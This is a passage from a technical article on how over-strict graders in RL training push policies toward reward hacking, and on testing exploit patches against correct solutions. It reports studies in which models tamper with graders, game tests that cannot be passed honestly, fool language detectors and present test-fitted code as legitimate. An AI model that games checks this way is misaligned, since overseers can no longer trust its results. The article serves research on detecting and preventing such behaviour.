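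The restrictions changed how an agent could reach an answer but not which answers counted as correct, because the grader recomputed the expected results on hidden data in both conditions. Thaman's tasks specify their steps and output files in detail. Unlike the Pylint test, the checks on how the agent did the work therefore mostly enforced instructions it had received.

The average could have stayed steady even if some correct work was wrongly rejected. Runs that would have cheated may have succeeded honestly under the restrictions, offsetting other honest runs that now failed. But so few runs cheated that this could hide a loss of at most a few points. A larger uncertainty is that Thaman evaluated finished models and did not train any. A policy in training tries more unusual approaches, so a strict output format may reject more of its honest attempts.

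### Withholding reward from suspected cheats

A detector can affect training in several ways. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains four correct programs and four wrong ones, none of them reward hacks, and the detector flags one of the correct programs. The training code might give the flagged rollout zero reward, give it a penalty of −1, or drop it and calculate the advantages from the other seven.

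| Response to the accusation | Accused correct program | Other correct programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Penalty of −1 | −1.89 | +1.13 | −0.38 |
| Drop the rollout | none | +1.15 | −0.87 |

If a correct program is wrongly flagged as reward hacking, giving it zero reward has the same effect as a failed test. Giving it a penalty is much worse, because training then discourages the correct program far more strongly than the wrong ones. Dropping the rollout only wastes it.

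*Steering RL Training* compared penalties with dropping in experiments on Qwen3-4B. The model trained on programming problems in an environment with a deliberate flaw that let it interfere with its own tests. Without a detector, it learned to use the flaw within about 100 steps and eventually exploited it on 79% of evaluation problems. With a perfect detector, both methods nearly eliminated the exploit, and the model programmed slightly better than one trained without the flaw.

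The researchers then deliberately made the detector less accurate, which led to worse programming under both methods. Penalties blocked the exploit more reliably, but at the same detector accuracy they also harmed programming skill more, by a modest 2.3%. The researchers suggest that when the detector is often wrong, the model learns to avoid harmless features of penalised rollouts.

Another detector, a language model, caught roughly 85 to 95% of exploits during training, but only about half of its verdicts were right overall. Because it was right much more often on exploits, it must have wrongly flagged at least half of the honest rollouts. Penalizing flagged rollouts still gave some protection against the exploit, but the model learned to cheat in two of the three runs that dropped them instead. Both methods noticeably harmed learning.

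False positives can help an exploit spread. In one run with a different detector, which read the model's internal activity, the training program eventually dropped more than half of all rollouts. The few exploits the detector missed then made up a larger share of the remaining rollouts, and the model learned from them.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the harm a detector will do. A team needs to know how many honest rollouts the detector flags, and audits often measure something else. Thaman checked 50 runs that the benchmark's rules had flagged and found that three (6%) were honest. This share of flagged runs would change with the policy's behaviour, just as the share of mistaken rejections does. The rules flagged about 6.5% of all runs, so they wrongly flagged roughly 0.4%, which is a low rate.

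## New workarounds that over-strict graders encourage

When a detector discards honest rollouts, the exploits it misses make up a larger share of what the policy learns from. Any grader that rejects correct work has a similar effect, because training reinforces whatever the grader still accepts. The policy may change only the form of its answers, which is harmless, for example by writing a correct answer in a different notation. It may also produce worse work by fitting it to details of the tests, or find a new exploit that earns reward without doing the task.

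### Why scarce rewards favour exploits

Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains four correct answers, three wrong ones and one exploit that the grader accepts. The table shows the advantages under GRPO when the grader rejects none, two or all four of the correct answers.

| Correct answers rejected | Exploit | Accepted correct answers | Rejected correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
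| None | +0.77 | +0.77 | none | −1.29 |
| Two | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| All four | +2.65 | none | −0.38 | −0.38 |

The exploit earns a reward of 1 in every row, but its advantage more than triples as the other rollouts earn less. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows formally that expected reward depends on the total share of responses the grader accepts, regardless of how many are correct answers and how many are hacks. False negatives reduce the share of accepted correct answers without affecting the share of accepted hacks.

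Comparing average rewards gives a rough estimate of when an exploit will spread. Let s be the probability that an honest attempt is correct, FN the false-negative rate, and q the probability that an exploit attempt earns reward. An honest attempt earns s × (1 − FN) on average, and an exploit attempt earns q. Under Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the group's average, exploit attempts become more common if q is larger. If s is 0.5 and q is 0.4, honest attempts earn more when the grader has no false negatives, but the exploit spreads once the false-negative rate exceeds 20%. At a rate of 40%, honest attempts earn only 0.3 on average.

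If the exploit always works, q is 1, and the exploit earns more reward than honest work unless the policy solves every problem and the grader accepts every solution. Strictness then affects only how fast the exploit spreads. The policy also has to find the exploit. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

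### Changes of form

In an extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, which changed only the form of its answers. OLMo learned to fool the program that detected the language. Both models still had to do the arithmetic, because the grader accepted no wrong answers.

Even a change of form can cause problems outside training. A user who asks a question in English will probably not want the answer in Chinese, and the grader had no way to measure that.

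Ordinary graders create a milder form of the same pressure. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *xVerify* that rule-based graders have difficulty matching "one hundred" with "100". Training with such a grader encourages a policy to write digits, which does no harm. The models that Hu and colleagues trained adjusted to the required format in the same way.

An over-strict grader can also penalize some languages more than others. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) examined an exact-match grader on school mathematics problems in several languages. The grader accepted no wrong answers from any of three models, but the share of correct answers it rejected depended strongly on the language. The paper traces these rejections to one formatting habit per model, not to weaker reasoning. In Japanese, for example, a model could solve most of the problems and still earn little reward. The policy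 can learn to drop the habit if some rollouts avoid it. Otherwise, switching language may be the easiest way to earn reward, as it was for Qwen.

### Fitting the tests

Narrow tests can reward a policy for using details that its instructions don't contain. In one Django task from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. The model had apparently learned this from Django's public release notes.

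GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. That is 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the leading score had risen in the previous six months. Memory may not explain all 31, but other evidence suggests that models from several companies remembered some of the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models that had seen the problems were more likely to pass the underspecified tests.

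A program with the right parameter is not a cheat, and a trusted judge would accept it. The harm in training would come from comparing it with other rollouts. If seven rollouts fix the reported problem without the remembered parameter and one includes it, only that one earns reward. The policy then learns to guess what the hidden tests check instead of following the description. This is an inference, because OpenAI observed finished models, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in training, in the task whose only rewarded attempt went beyond its description.

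### Exploits that return

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that models return to exploits when honest solutions rarely earn rewards. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. The models could tamper with the grader, though no prompt told them to.

Training went through three phases in all five runs of each model. For about the first ten steps, the models tried to tamper with the grader in many rollouts, but most attempts failed. They then switched to solving problems honestly until about step 25. They solved few, so they returned to tampering, this time with a method that worked. Thus q was low at first and then rose well above the honest success rate.

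After 200 steps, Phi-4-mini exploited the grader on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. With tampering blocked, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems and Llama solved 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for models trained without access to the grader.

Wu and Tang tested their explanation in two ways. First, they replaced the hard problems with easy ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to the exploit. Llama, which solved fewer of the easy problems, still returned to it.

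They then kept the easier problems and capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, with caps from 50 down to 10 out of 256 rollouts per step. With lower caps, both models had a shorter honest phase and returned to the exploit sooner. Phi-4-mini had stayed honest on these problems without a cap, so their difficulty cannot explain its return to the exploit.

Like a strict grader, the cap withholds credit from correct work. But the training program drops the surplus rollouts, whereas a strict grader would give them zero reward, which usually pushes the policy away from them. The cap also removes a larger share of correct rollouts as the policy improves, while a grader with a fixed false-negative rate rejects the same share throughout. A cap of 10 removes about 17% of 12 correct rollouts and 90% of 100.

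Exploits can also return after a patch simply because the patch closed only one of several. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to plan strategies in 72 simulated systems of regulations. Whenever the model found a loophole, the training program added a rule against it and gave zero reward to later plans that broke the rule. The model moved on to subtler loopholes, and the process did not stabilize. A new exploit after a patch is therefore not in itself a sign of over-strict grading, and the experiment did not test whether the added rules also blocked honest plans.

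### Tests that only cheating can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied the extreme case, in which the grader rejects every correct solution. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects the wrong result, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible results. The models could read the tests but were told to follow the task description and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating.

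On 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 shorter contest problems, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. The experiment tested finished models from 2025 without training them, so the rates measure how often models cheat when honest work cannot pass, but not how a policy would learn to cheat.

Several variations fit the idea that models cheat more when they see no other way to succeed:

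- Allowing repeated submissions, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.
- Letting a model stop and flag a faulty task for a human cut GPT-5's rate on those tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.
- On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told it to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. A prompt that also told it to stop and explain any flawed test reduced this to 1%.

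The last result shows that how a model understands its instructions matters, in addition to how rarely it succeeds, since the tests were equally impossible under both prompts. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero. Training programs often hide tests too, but a policy in training can still learn about them from its rewards over many attempts.

Some of the cheating looked like ordinary engineering, and a reviewer can easily mistake code fitted to a faulty test for an honest solution. One Django task was to replace outdated option names with new ones, but the altered test gave priority to an outdated name. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and described its choice as backward compatibility. Another model, asked to look for cheating, accepted the explanation.

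### Strictness or difficulty

Most of the evidence on scarce rewards comes from making tasks harder, not graders stricter. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberately flawed grader. They used three problem sets of equal size, of which the untrained model could solve 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a monitor, all the runs on the hardest set learned the exploit, compared with 60% on the easiest. With only ten runs per set, that gap could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that easier problems delay the exploit, which appeared about 70 steps later on the easiest set across runs with and without monitors. Doubling the length of the easy runs changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay the exploit.

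Tests of finished models also often show more cheating when an honest solution is harder to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, and most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cheating became less common as the datasets grew. The paper attributes this to larger datasets making an honest solution easier to find.

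Thaman also compared standard tasks with harder variants, and all 13 models exploited the harder ones more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Two Claude models that never exploited the standard tasks exploited the harder ones in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs, though neither increase is statistically significant by itself.

The harder variants had up to ten times as much data and tighter time and memory limits, but they also had stricter output formats and more hidden checks. Successful honest runs needed a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Because difficulty and strictness increased together, their effects cannot be separated in this comparison. If the instructions stated the stricter format, rejecting output in a different format would not be a false negative, though it would still make rewards for honest work rarer.

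Models don't always cheat more on harder tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models cheated less on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, which the paper attributes to the exploits being harder to carry out. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini likewise found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks than on those of harder ones. They suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated codebase before it can cheat.

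This is why evidence about difficulty does not transfer directly to strict graders. A harder task lowers s but may also lower q. A stricter grader lowers the reward for honest work, but q may stay unchanged if the exploit bypasses the new checks. In that case, strictness could encourage exploits more reliably than difficulty does.

Egashira and colleagues varied the grader's strictness while an exploit was available, and making the grader also reject a format made little difference. But the exploit already dominated under the more lenient grader, so extra strictness could change little.

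A cleaner test would use an exploit that only sometimes works and train the same model in three conditions. In the first, the model solves 40% of the problems and the grader accepts every correct answer. In the second, the grader rejects half of the correct answers to the same problems at random. In the third, the grader accepts every correct answer, but the problems are harder and the model solves only 20%. The average reward for honest work starts at 0.2 in both the second and third conditions. If scarcity of reward alone drives the exploit, it should spread at about the same rate in both, and more slowly or not at all in the first. The experimenters would also have to measure how often the exploit works in each condition, since harder problems might make it less reliable. The training environments that Wong and colleagues have published would be a convenient starting point.

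## Testing a patch against correct solutions before release

An over-strict patch is cheapest to fix before training starts, when a team can still run the new grader on solutions that it knows to be correct. The following order goes from the quickest check to the most laborious:

1. Run the reference solution, which the patched grader must accept.
2. Run a known-good set, a collection of correct solutions that differ in method and format.
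3. Let an independent solver, either a person or a model, attempt the patched task without seeing the reference solution or the grader's code.
4. Regrade stored rollouts with both the old and the new grader, and label a sample of those whose verdict changed.

A team that revises the patch after a failed check should rerun every check, because the revision may break something that worked before.

### The reference solution

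Testing a patch against a correct solution takes a single run and catches patches that are simply broken. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write command-line tasks, pairs this test with a check that an empty submission fails.

Tests written by language models often fail even on the reference solution. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan had a model write extra tests for 11 programming tasks that an audit had marked for repair. A model judge then read each new test and assessed whether it would block a known exploit. By its verdicts, the new tests repaired 10 of the 11 tasks. But when Rajan ran eight of the endorsed tests, six failed on the reference solution, the test runner could not load another, and only one worked as intended. Some of the six asserted the wrong behaviour, and others crashed, including one that passed the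 same argument to a function twice. The judge had identified what each test should check but missed that the code did not check it.

Rajan then ran every new test on the reference solution before showing the test to the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) failed. The procedure repaired 9 tasks with retries, but would have repaired only 3 if it couldn't replace failed tests. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt that asked for different kinds.

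"Repaired" here means that the reference solution passed the new tests and that the judge predicted the tests would block the exploits. The procedure tried no other correct solution, so it would not catch a test that is too narrow, such as one that requires the reference solution's function names. It also relied on the judge's prediction about the exploits, although running each new test on the stored exploit would have shown whether the test blocked it.

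### What the reference solution missed in KernelBench

In the loop of attacks and patches that Zhong and colleagues designed, a third model guards against over-strict patches. The three roles work as follows:

- The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task, with up to three attempts per round.
- If an attempt succeeds, the fixer edits a copy of the grader to block the exploit, unless it decides that the attempt was legitimate.
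- The solver attempts the patched task honestly, once. If the grader accepts the attempt, the patch stays. If not, the program discards the patch and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

Before the first round, the solver gets up to four attempts at the unpatched task. The program drops any task the solver cannot solve, because a later failure would not show whether the patch was at fault.

For the GPU tasks, which come from the KernelBench benchmark, the team saved time by running the reference solution in place of the solver. The team worked on the 100 tasks in the benchmark's first level, which share one grader design, and the fixers could copy patches from one task to another. To measure the effect, the team collected 49 honest programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50 from Claude Opus 4.7 for one task, square matrix multiplication, and scored them with successive versions of the grader.

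| Version of the grader | Gemini programs accepted | Opus programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 90% |
| Round 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Round 11 | 94% | 22% |
| Round 13, final | 0% | 0% |
| Final, with two defences relaxed | 98% | 92% |

The reference solution passed throughout because it used neither of the features that the patches broke. One patch disabled parts of Python that let a program inspect the code that called it, because a cheating program could use them to interfere with the grader. But `load_inline`, the loading function that the task instructions demonstrate, needs the same parts to find the file it has to compile.

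The other defence stopped submissions from hiding work in the background by running every timed trial in a new thread, a separate line of execution within the program. But some legitimate programs open their own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library during the first trial and reuse it in later ones, and that connection stops working in a different thread.

Round 11 shows why a known-good set needs solutions from more than one source. The fixer tested its patch on a small program that used `load_inline`, saw it fail, and narrowed the first defence. The grader then accepted nearly all of Gemini's programs, which mostly use a shared connection to the matrix library, but still rejected most of Opus's, which tend to open their own connection. A team that tested only Gemini's programs would have seen almost nothing wrong. In the next two rounds, the fixer imported patches from other tasks and brought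 the broad defence back. The known-good set therefore has to run on every new version of the grader, including versions that only merge existing patches.

The repair was easy once the team had an example of a correct program that the grader rejected. The team gave the fixer that program, the grader's code, and the test output, and asked for the smallest edit that would let the program pass. The fixer found both faults in a single call.

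But loosening a defence can reopen an exploit. After the same two changes, the success rate of Gemini's unaided attacks on the round 5 version rose from 0% to 61%, although attacks on the versions from round 8 onward still failed. A team that relaxes a patch should therefore rerun its stored exploits along with the correct solutions.

### Building a known-good set

Test suites that accept the reference solution often reject other correct ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had coding agents write tests for 619 real software problems and ran them on 27,749 correct fixes, about 45 per problem. GPT-5.6-sol's tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix for 59% of problems, but they accepted every collected correct fix for only 29%. At least half of the suites that met those first two conditions therefore rejected some other correct fix.

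The problems in this collection are harder than average because the team removed those that most agents found easy. A fix counted as correct if it passed the project's official tests, which may also have faults. The figures show that accepting the reference solution is weak evidence that a test will accept other correct solutions, but they do not predict how often an exploit patch will be too strict, because the agents were writing tests for a bug report and had no exploit to block.

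In one of these problems, the web server Caddy would not start if a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. The model's test checked for this bug, but it also failed any fix that didn't give an error message when the setting was empty. Neither the bug report nor the official tests required that message. The reference fix passed the model's test, but only 49% of the other correct fixes did.

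A good set of correct solutions varies in method as well as wording. Lu and colleagues describe two correct fixes for a bug in the Redis database that are in different files and share almost no text. One changes how the scripting code formats a number, and the other changes a condition in a conversion library. A test that checks the stored value accepts both, but a test that requires a call to a particular function may accept only one. The team removed near-duplicates by comparing the text of the fixes, then kept at most 128 per problem, choosing those most different from one another. A training team can select from its own stored successes in the same way.

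Zeng and colleagues built their sets of correct solutions from recorded sessions of weaker models. They kept a session only if it still earned full reward when replayed and a check found no exploit in it. They then added the reference solution and, as hardening went on, new successes by the solver. The check for exploits is essential because if a team keeps everything the old grader accepted, some exploits will enter the set, and a good patch will look too strict when it rejects them. In mathematics, a program can also generate many correct answers by rewriting the reference answer in forms that are equal by construction, as in *Where the Verifier Fails*.

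A person or model writing a patch can also overfit it to the known-good set. Zeng and colleagues show the fixer some of the collected solutions but warn it that these are only a sample and tell it to check behaviour, so that other correct solutions still pass. Another precaution is to hide part of the set from whoever writes the patch.

The full procedure replays the known-good set, runs a new solver, and has a model read the patch and block it if it changes what counts as completing the task. To measure what each check contributed, the team hardened 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench with different checks switched off. Claude Opus 5 then made three honest attempts at each task.

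| Checks on each patch | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|
| No patches, original graders | 93.1% |
| Review, replay and new solver | 91.2% |
| Replay and new solver | 93.5% |
| Review and new solver | 87.6% |
| Review and replay | 91.5% |
| None | 71.2% |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so differences of two points may be chance, but the loss of about 20 points without any checks is not. The checks overlap, since removing any one of them caused a much smaller loss than removing all three. Replay seems to have mattered most. The full procedure cost about $1.45 per task in model calls, not counting some judging and review calls, so expense is a weak reason to skip it.

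### Letting an independent solver try

A known-good set contains only solutions that someone has already produced. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to write a command-line program that classifies images. The fixer let the grader copy only listed files from the agent's workspace, to keep out files that could help an agent cheat. All 11 stored solutions passed. A new solver then wrote a correct program that failed because it depended on a second file, which was not on the list. The fixer added the file and kept its other defences, and the new solution and the stored ones all passed.

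A solver may also fail because it made a mistake. After a failure, Zeng and colleagues therefore have a second solver try the task, with access to the grader's code and instructions to solve the task honestly. They use the result only as feedback for the fixer. If the informed solver passes where the uninformed one failed, the grader may require something that the task description does not mention. With one attempt each, this is weak evidence, since the second solver may just have been luckier, but it gives an engineer a place to look.

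A single successful solve is also weak evidence that a patch is safe. Zhong and colleagues used a model as the solver in their experiment on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, but the share of honest attempts accepted still fell from 76.1% with the original graders to 65.2% with the patched ones. If the model's skill stayed the same and nearly all of the original graders' acceptances were sound, the patched graders rejected about one in seven attempts that the original ones would have accepted.

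The safeguard let this through because it required only one accepted solution per patch. A patch that rejects 30% of correct solutions has a 70% chance of accepting the one it is tested on. If it fails and the fixer proposes an equally strict patch, the chance that at least one of the two passes is 91%.

One patch that got through concerned a faulty program for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Agents could cheat by falsely reporting that the calculation had converged. The fixer blocked this exploit by adding a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference. But the test also rejected legitimate programs that used regularization, a common technique for keeping a model's coefficients small, because regularization changes the gradients.

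Stronger checks reduce such losses but do not always prevent them. Zeng and colleagues report a loss of about two points or less on Terminal Bench. They also used all three checks on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, but the acceptance of honest attempts still fell from 94.2% to 90.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5, and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

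### Regrading stored rollouts

The first three checks can show that a patch rejects some correct solutions. A team can estimate how many of the policy's own correct answers the patch rejects by running the old and new graders on the same stored rollouts.

Suppose the old grader accepts 600 of 1,000 rollouts and the new one accepts 350, all of which the old one also accepted. The patch changed 250 verdicts from accept to reject. Reviewers label a random sample of these and find 60% exploits and 40% correct answers, so the patch blocked about 150 exploits and rejected about 100 correct answers. Adding the 350 answers that both graders accept gives about 450 correct answers, so the new grader's false-negative rate is 100 out of 450, or about 22%.

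The calculation assumes that the old grader rejected no correct answers. If 40 of the 400 rollouts that both graders reject were correct, the new grader would be rejecting 140 of 490 correct answers, or 29%. The patch would have caused 100 of those rejections, and the old grader already made the other 40. The calculation also assumes that all 350 answers accepted by both graders are correct. If 50 of them were undetected exploits, the new grader would be rejecting 100 of 400 correct answers, or 25%. A team can check both assumptions by labelling a smaller sample from each group.

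A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewers label 50 of the 250 changed verdicts and find 20 correct answers, the true share of correct answers among the 250 is probably between 28% and 52%. That means 70 to 130 correct answers wrongly rejected and a false-negative rate of about 17% to 27%. If most of the changes come from a few tasks or from one rule in the patch, it is better to sample from each task or rule separately, so that reviewers don't miss a small group of wrongly rejected answers.

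#### Which rollouts to use

Regrading is valid only if the patch would not have changed what the model submitted. Zhong and colleagues could reuse their KernelBench programs because the models had seen neither the grader's code nor its verdicts. An agent may work differently if the patch removes a file, blocks a tool or changes the prompt, or if the agent sees the new grader's verdicts before it resubmits. In these cases the team needs new attempts at the patched task.

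The rollouts used to test a patch should also include many honest attempts. Once a model relies mostly on an exploit, its latest rollouts may contain hardly any correct solutions to test the patch on, so rollouts from before the exploit spread, or from another model, are more useful.

It helps to test a patch on answers from several stages of training, because the way a model formats its answers changes as it trains. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a study of mathematics problems with images, describes checking an automatic scorer against about 340 answers that the researchers read by hand. One trained model's accuracy appeared to have collapsed to 6.9% because the scorer could not handle the way the model stated its final answer. Training had moved some models away from the patterns the scorer matched, so it did not score all the models equally. A patch tested only on the untrained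 model's answers could have the same fault.

Some verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as a test whose result depends on timing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes looking for inconsistent grades on identical or very similar submissions, which is one way to find such tests. Another is to run the old grader twice on the same rollouts. Timeouts and crashes also need a separate count because they require a different fix from a rule that rejects correct answers.

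#### Who decides what is correct

If a team treats the new grader as the standard, every answer it newly rejects counts as a blocked exploit, and its false-negative rate is zero by definition. The labels for which answers are correct have to come from an oracle, a slower and more trusted judgement. The labellers should not know which grader rejected an answer, or they may look for reasons to agree with it.

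Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, shows that the result of testing a patch depends heavily on how the responses are labelled. Ray ran several graders on the same saved responses and logged the disagreements. On 100 mathematics responses, 40 of them labelled correct in advance, Math-Verify accepted 50 and a stricter checker accepted 40. The ten responses that only Math-Verify accepted were all labelled wrong, so the stricter checker made no mistakes according to these labels.

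However, the ten responses gave the right value in ordinary prose, without the marker that Ray's rules required for a final answer. If they are counted as correct, the stricter checker rejected 10 of 50 correct answers, or 20%. It could also read a smaller share of the responses, 76% compared with 90%. Ray recommends reporting this share and the overall acceptance rate alongside the error rates, because a grader can avoid false positives by accepting fewer kinds of answer.

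Some rollouts are hard to label even with clear rules. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight under an airline's policy. The model used a loophole in the policy to get the customer a better result than the test's designers had expected, so the test marked it as a failure. Reviewers could call this an exploit or an excellent solution. A third label for disputed cases lets a team report the false-negative rate with and without them.

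Real outputs can be more informative than invented test cases. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes abandoning a hand-written test suite for graders written by a language model. A researcher with graduate training in the relevant mathematics judged 177 outputs from trained models instead. The graders had accepted 101 and rejected 76, and the researchers traced no error to a faulty grader. This is reassuring about the rejections in the sample, but it does not give a false-negative rate, because the proportion of outputs rejected may differ in training.

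### How many correct solutions are enough

If a grader rejects a share r of correct solutions, the chance that it accepts all of n independent ones is (1 − r)ⁿ. A grader can therefore accept every correct solution in the test and still reject others. The table shows the highest false-negative rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no rejections.

| Correct solutions tested, none rejected | False-negative rate not yet ruled out |
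|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A patched grader that accepts the reference solution could still reject most other correct solutions. The 11 stored solutions to the image-classification task could all have passed a grader that rejected nearly a quarter of correct work. Even if a grader accepts 60 out of 60 correct solutions, its rate of wrongful rejection could still be near 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% requires about 300 correct solutions, all accepted.

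Even a moderately large test with few wrong rejections can leave the true rejection rate uncertain. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a blinded human audit of 200 cases, half of them valid. The grader wrongly rejected two valid cases, a rate of 2.0%, but with about 100 valid cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. The grader's few errors involved numerical tolerances and geometrically equivalent shapes, so the next known-good set should include cases of these kinds.

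These calculations require independent solutions, and a team may learn little more from 60 programs that use the same method than from one. Solutions to the same problem also tend to pass or fail together. With the correlation of 0.53 that Xin measured, 480 solutions, eight for each of 60 problems, would provide about as much information as 100 independent ones.

A low average rate can also hide a class of answers that the grader always rejects. If intervals make up 3% of the correct answers, a random sample of 60 has a 16% chance of containing none. But a single interval in the known-good set would reveal the fault. A team therefore needs at least a few solutions of every known type to find such classes, and a larger random sample to estimate the overall rate.

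The Terminal Bench results show that even a substantial loss can be hard to confirm. Zhong and colleagues compared three honest attempts per task before and after hardening. The share of attempts accepted fell by 10.9 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.011, meaning that a difference this large would arise about 1% of the time if hardening had no effect. The share of tasks with at least one accepted attempt fell by almost as much, from 84.4% to 74.0%, but the p-value for that drop is 0.112, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

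Neither test quite fits the data. The first assumes that the attempts, about 230 in each condition, are independent, although attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. The second uses only 77 tasks, and it misses a grader that used to accept all three attempts and now accepts one. Both also ignore that the same tasks appear before and after hardening.

A paired test looks only at the tasks whose outcome changed. Lu and colleagues use one called McNemar's test to compare models on the same problems. In Terminal Bench, the number of solved tasks fell from 65 to 57. If eight tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way, the exact form of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.008. If twelve were lost and four gained, the p-value is 0.077. Recording the outcome for each task lets a team tell these cases apart and gives it a list of graders to inspect.

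A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a patch is harmless. By a standard approximation, the task-level figures are consistent with anything from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 23 points. A team that approves the patches because the result was not significant could end up with a grader that rejects a large share of correct work.

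## Detecting over-strict grading during training

A test before release uses existing answers, but training changes the answers the grader has to judge. The grader's error rates can therefore change even if nobody edits its code.

### Why error rates shift

Suppose 85% of the training problems have whole-number answers and 15% have intervals, and a patched grader accepts every correct whole number but no intervals. Early in training, the policy solves 40% of the whole-number problems and 5% of the interval problems, so the grader rejects about 2% of all correct answers. Later, the policy solves 80% of the whole-number problems and 60% of the interval problems, and the same grader rejects about 12%. A team that tested the patch on early rollouts would have measured the 2% rate.

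The false-negative rate can also fall. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, policies learned to avoid a format that the grader rejected, and most false negatives disappeared.

For real graders, the evidence is mostly indirect. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that rule-based graders accept a smaller share of correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, but it compared different models, not one model at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat the idea that errors shift during training as a hypothesis for graders that compare answers with a reference. They cite a clearer shift, this time toward leniency, in a judge without a reference. The judge, also tested outside training, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

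Xu and colleagues followed policies through training. By the end, the grader had wrongly rejected at least one rollout for 46.7% of problems with one model and 50.5% with the other. This count is cumulative, so it does not prove that the grader became less accurate, and it is more useful for finding problems to inspect. About 20% of all rollouts were wrongly rejected. Since these all came from the affected half of the problems, the grader must have wrongly rejected roughly 40% of the rollouts for those problems.

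### Signals to log

Engineers can use training logs to decide where to look for wrong rejections, but not to prove that a rejection was wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a version of this for wrong answers that a grader accepts. The rewards would be the same if those answers were correct, so no monitor that uses only the training record can distinguish the two cases. The proof assumes a grader with no false negatives, but the same reasoning applies to rejected answers. Proving that a rejection was wrong requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that 0.5 equals 1/2.

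The simplest signal is the share of all-zero groups, which are problems for which no rollout earns any reward. *Minerva* (2026), a project that trains models to analyse cyber threats, tracks this share. A jump right after a patch is easy to see, but it may only mean that exploits have stopped earning reward. The share also depends on the number of rollouts per problem. Raising that number from 8 to 12 lowered the share for one of *Minerva*'s models. A training program that discards all-zero groups has to count them first.

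Problems that stay at zero reward while the policy improves elsewhere are more suspicious than a high share of zero-reward problems at one moment. When Zhang and colleagues followed their never-solved tasks through training, the tasks that had passed the audit began to earn reward, while the flawed ones stayed unsolved. *LegoEnv* (2026), which generates training environments automatically, reported a similar result. A teacher model failed all eight attempts in 1,324 of 4,662 environments, and only a quarter of these were sound but too hard. The rest were flawed, though they had passed the initial checks and looked like reasonable tasks. Those checks could not catch a grader that required a value the task never mentioned, because the reference solution contained that value.

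A faulty task can have a success rate above zero. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that after repairs to the benchmark Terminal-Bench, success rates on three command-line tasks, averaged over many agents, rose from 5% to between 67% and 80%. An alarm set at zero would have missed all three. Logging the acceptance rate for each problem source and answer type, and comparing it with the rate before the patch, can help reveal such faults. If acceptance falls for intervals but not for whole numbers, a matching rule is the likely cause, although blocking an exploit that worked only on interval problems would produce the same pattern.

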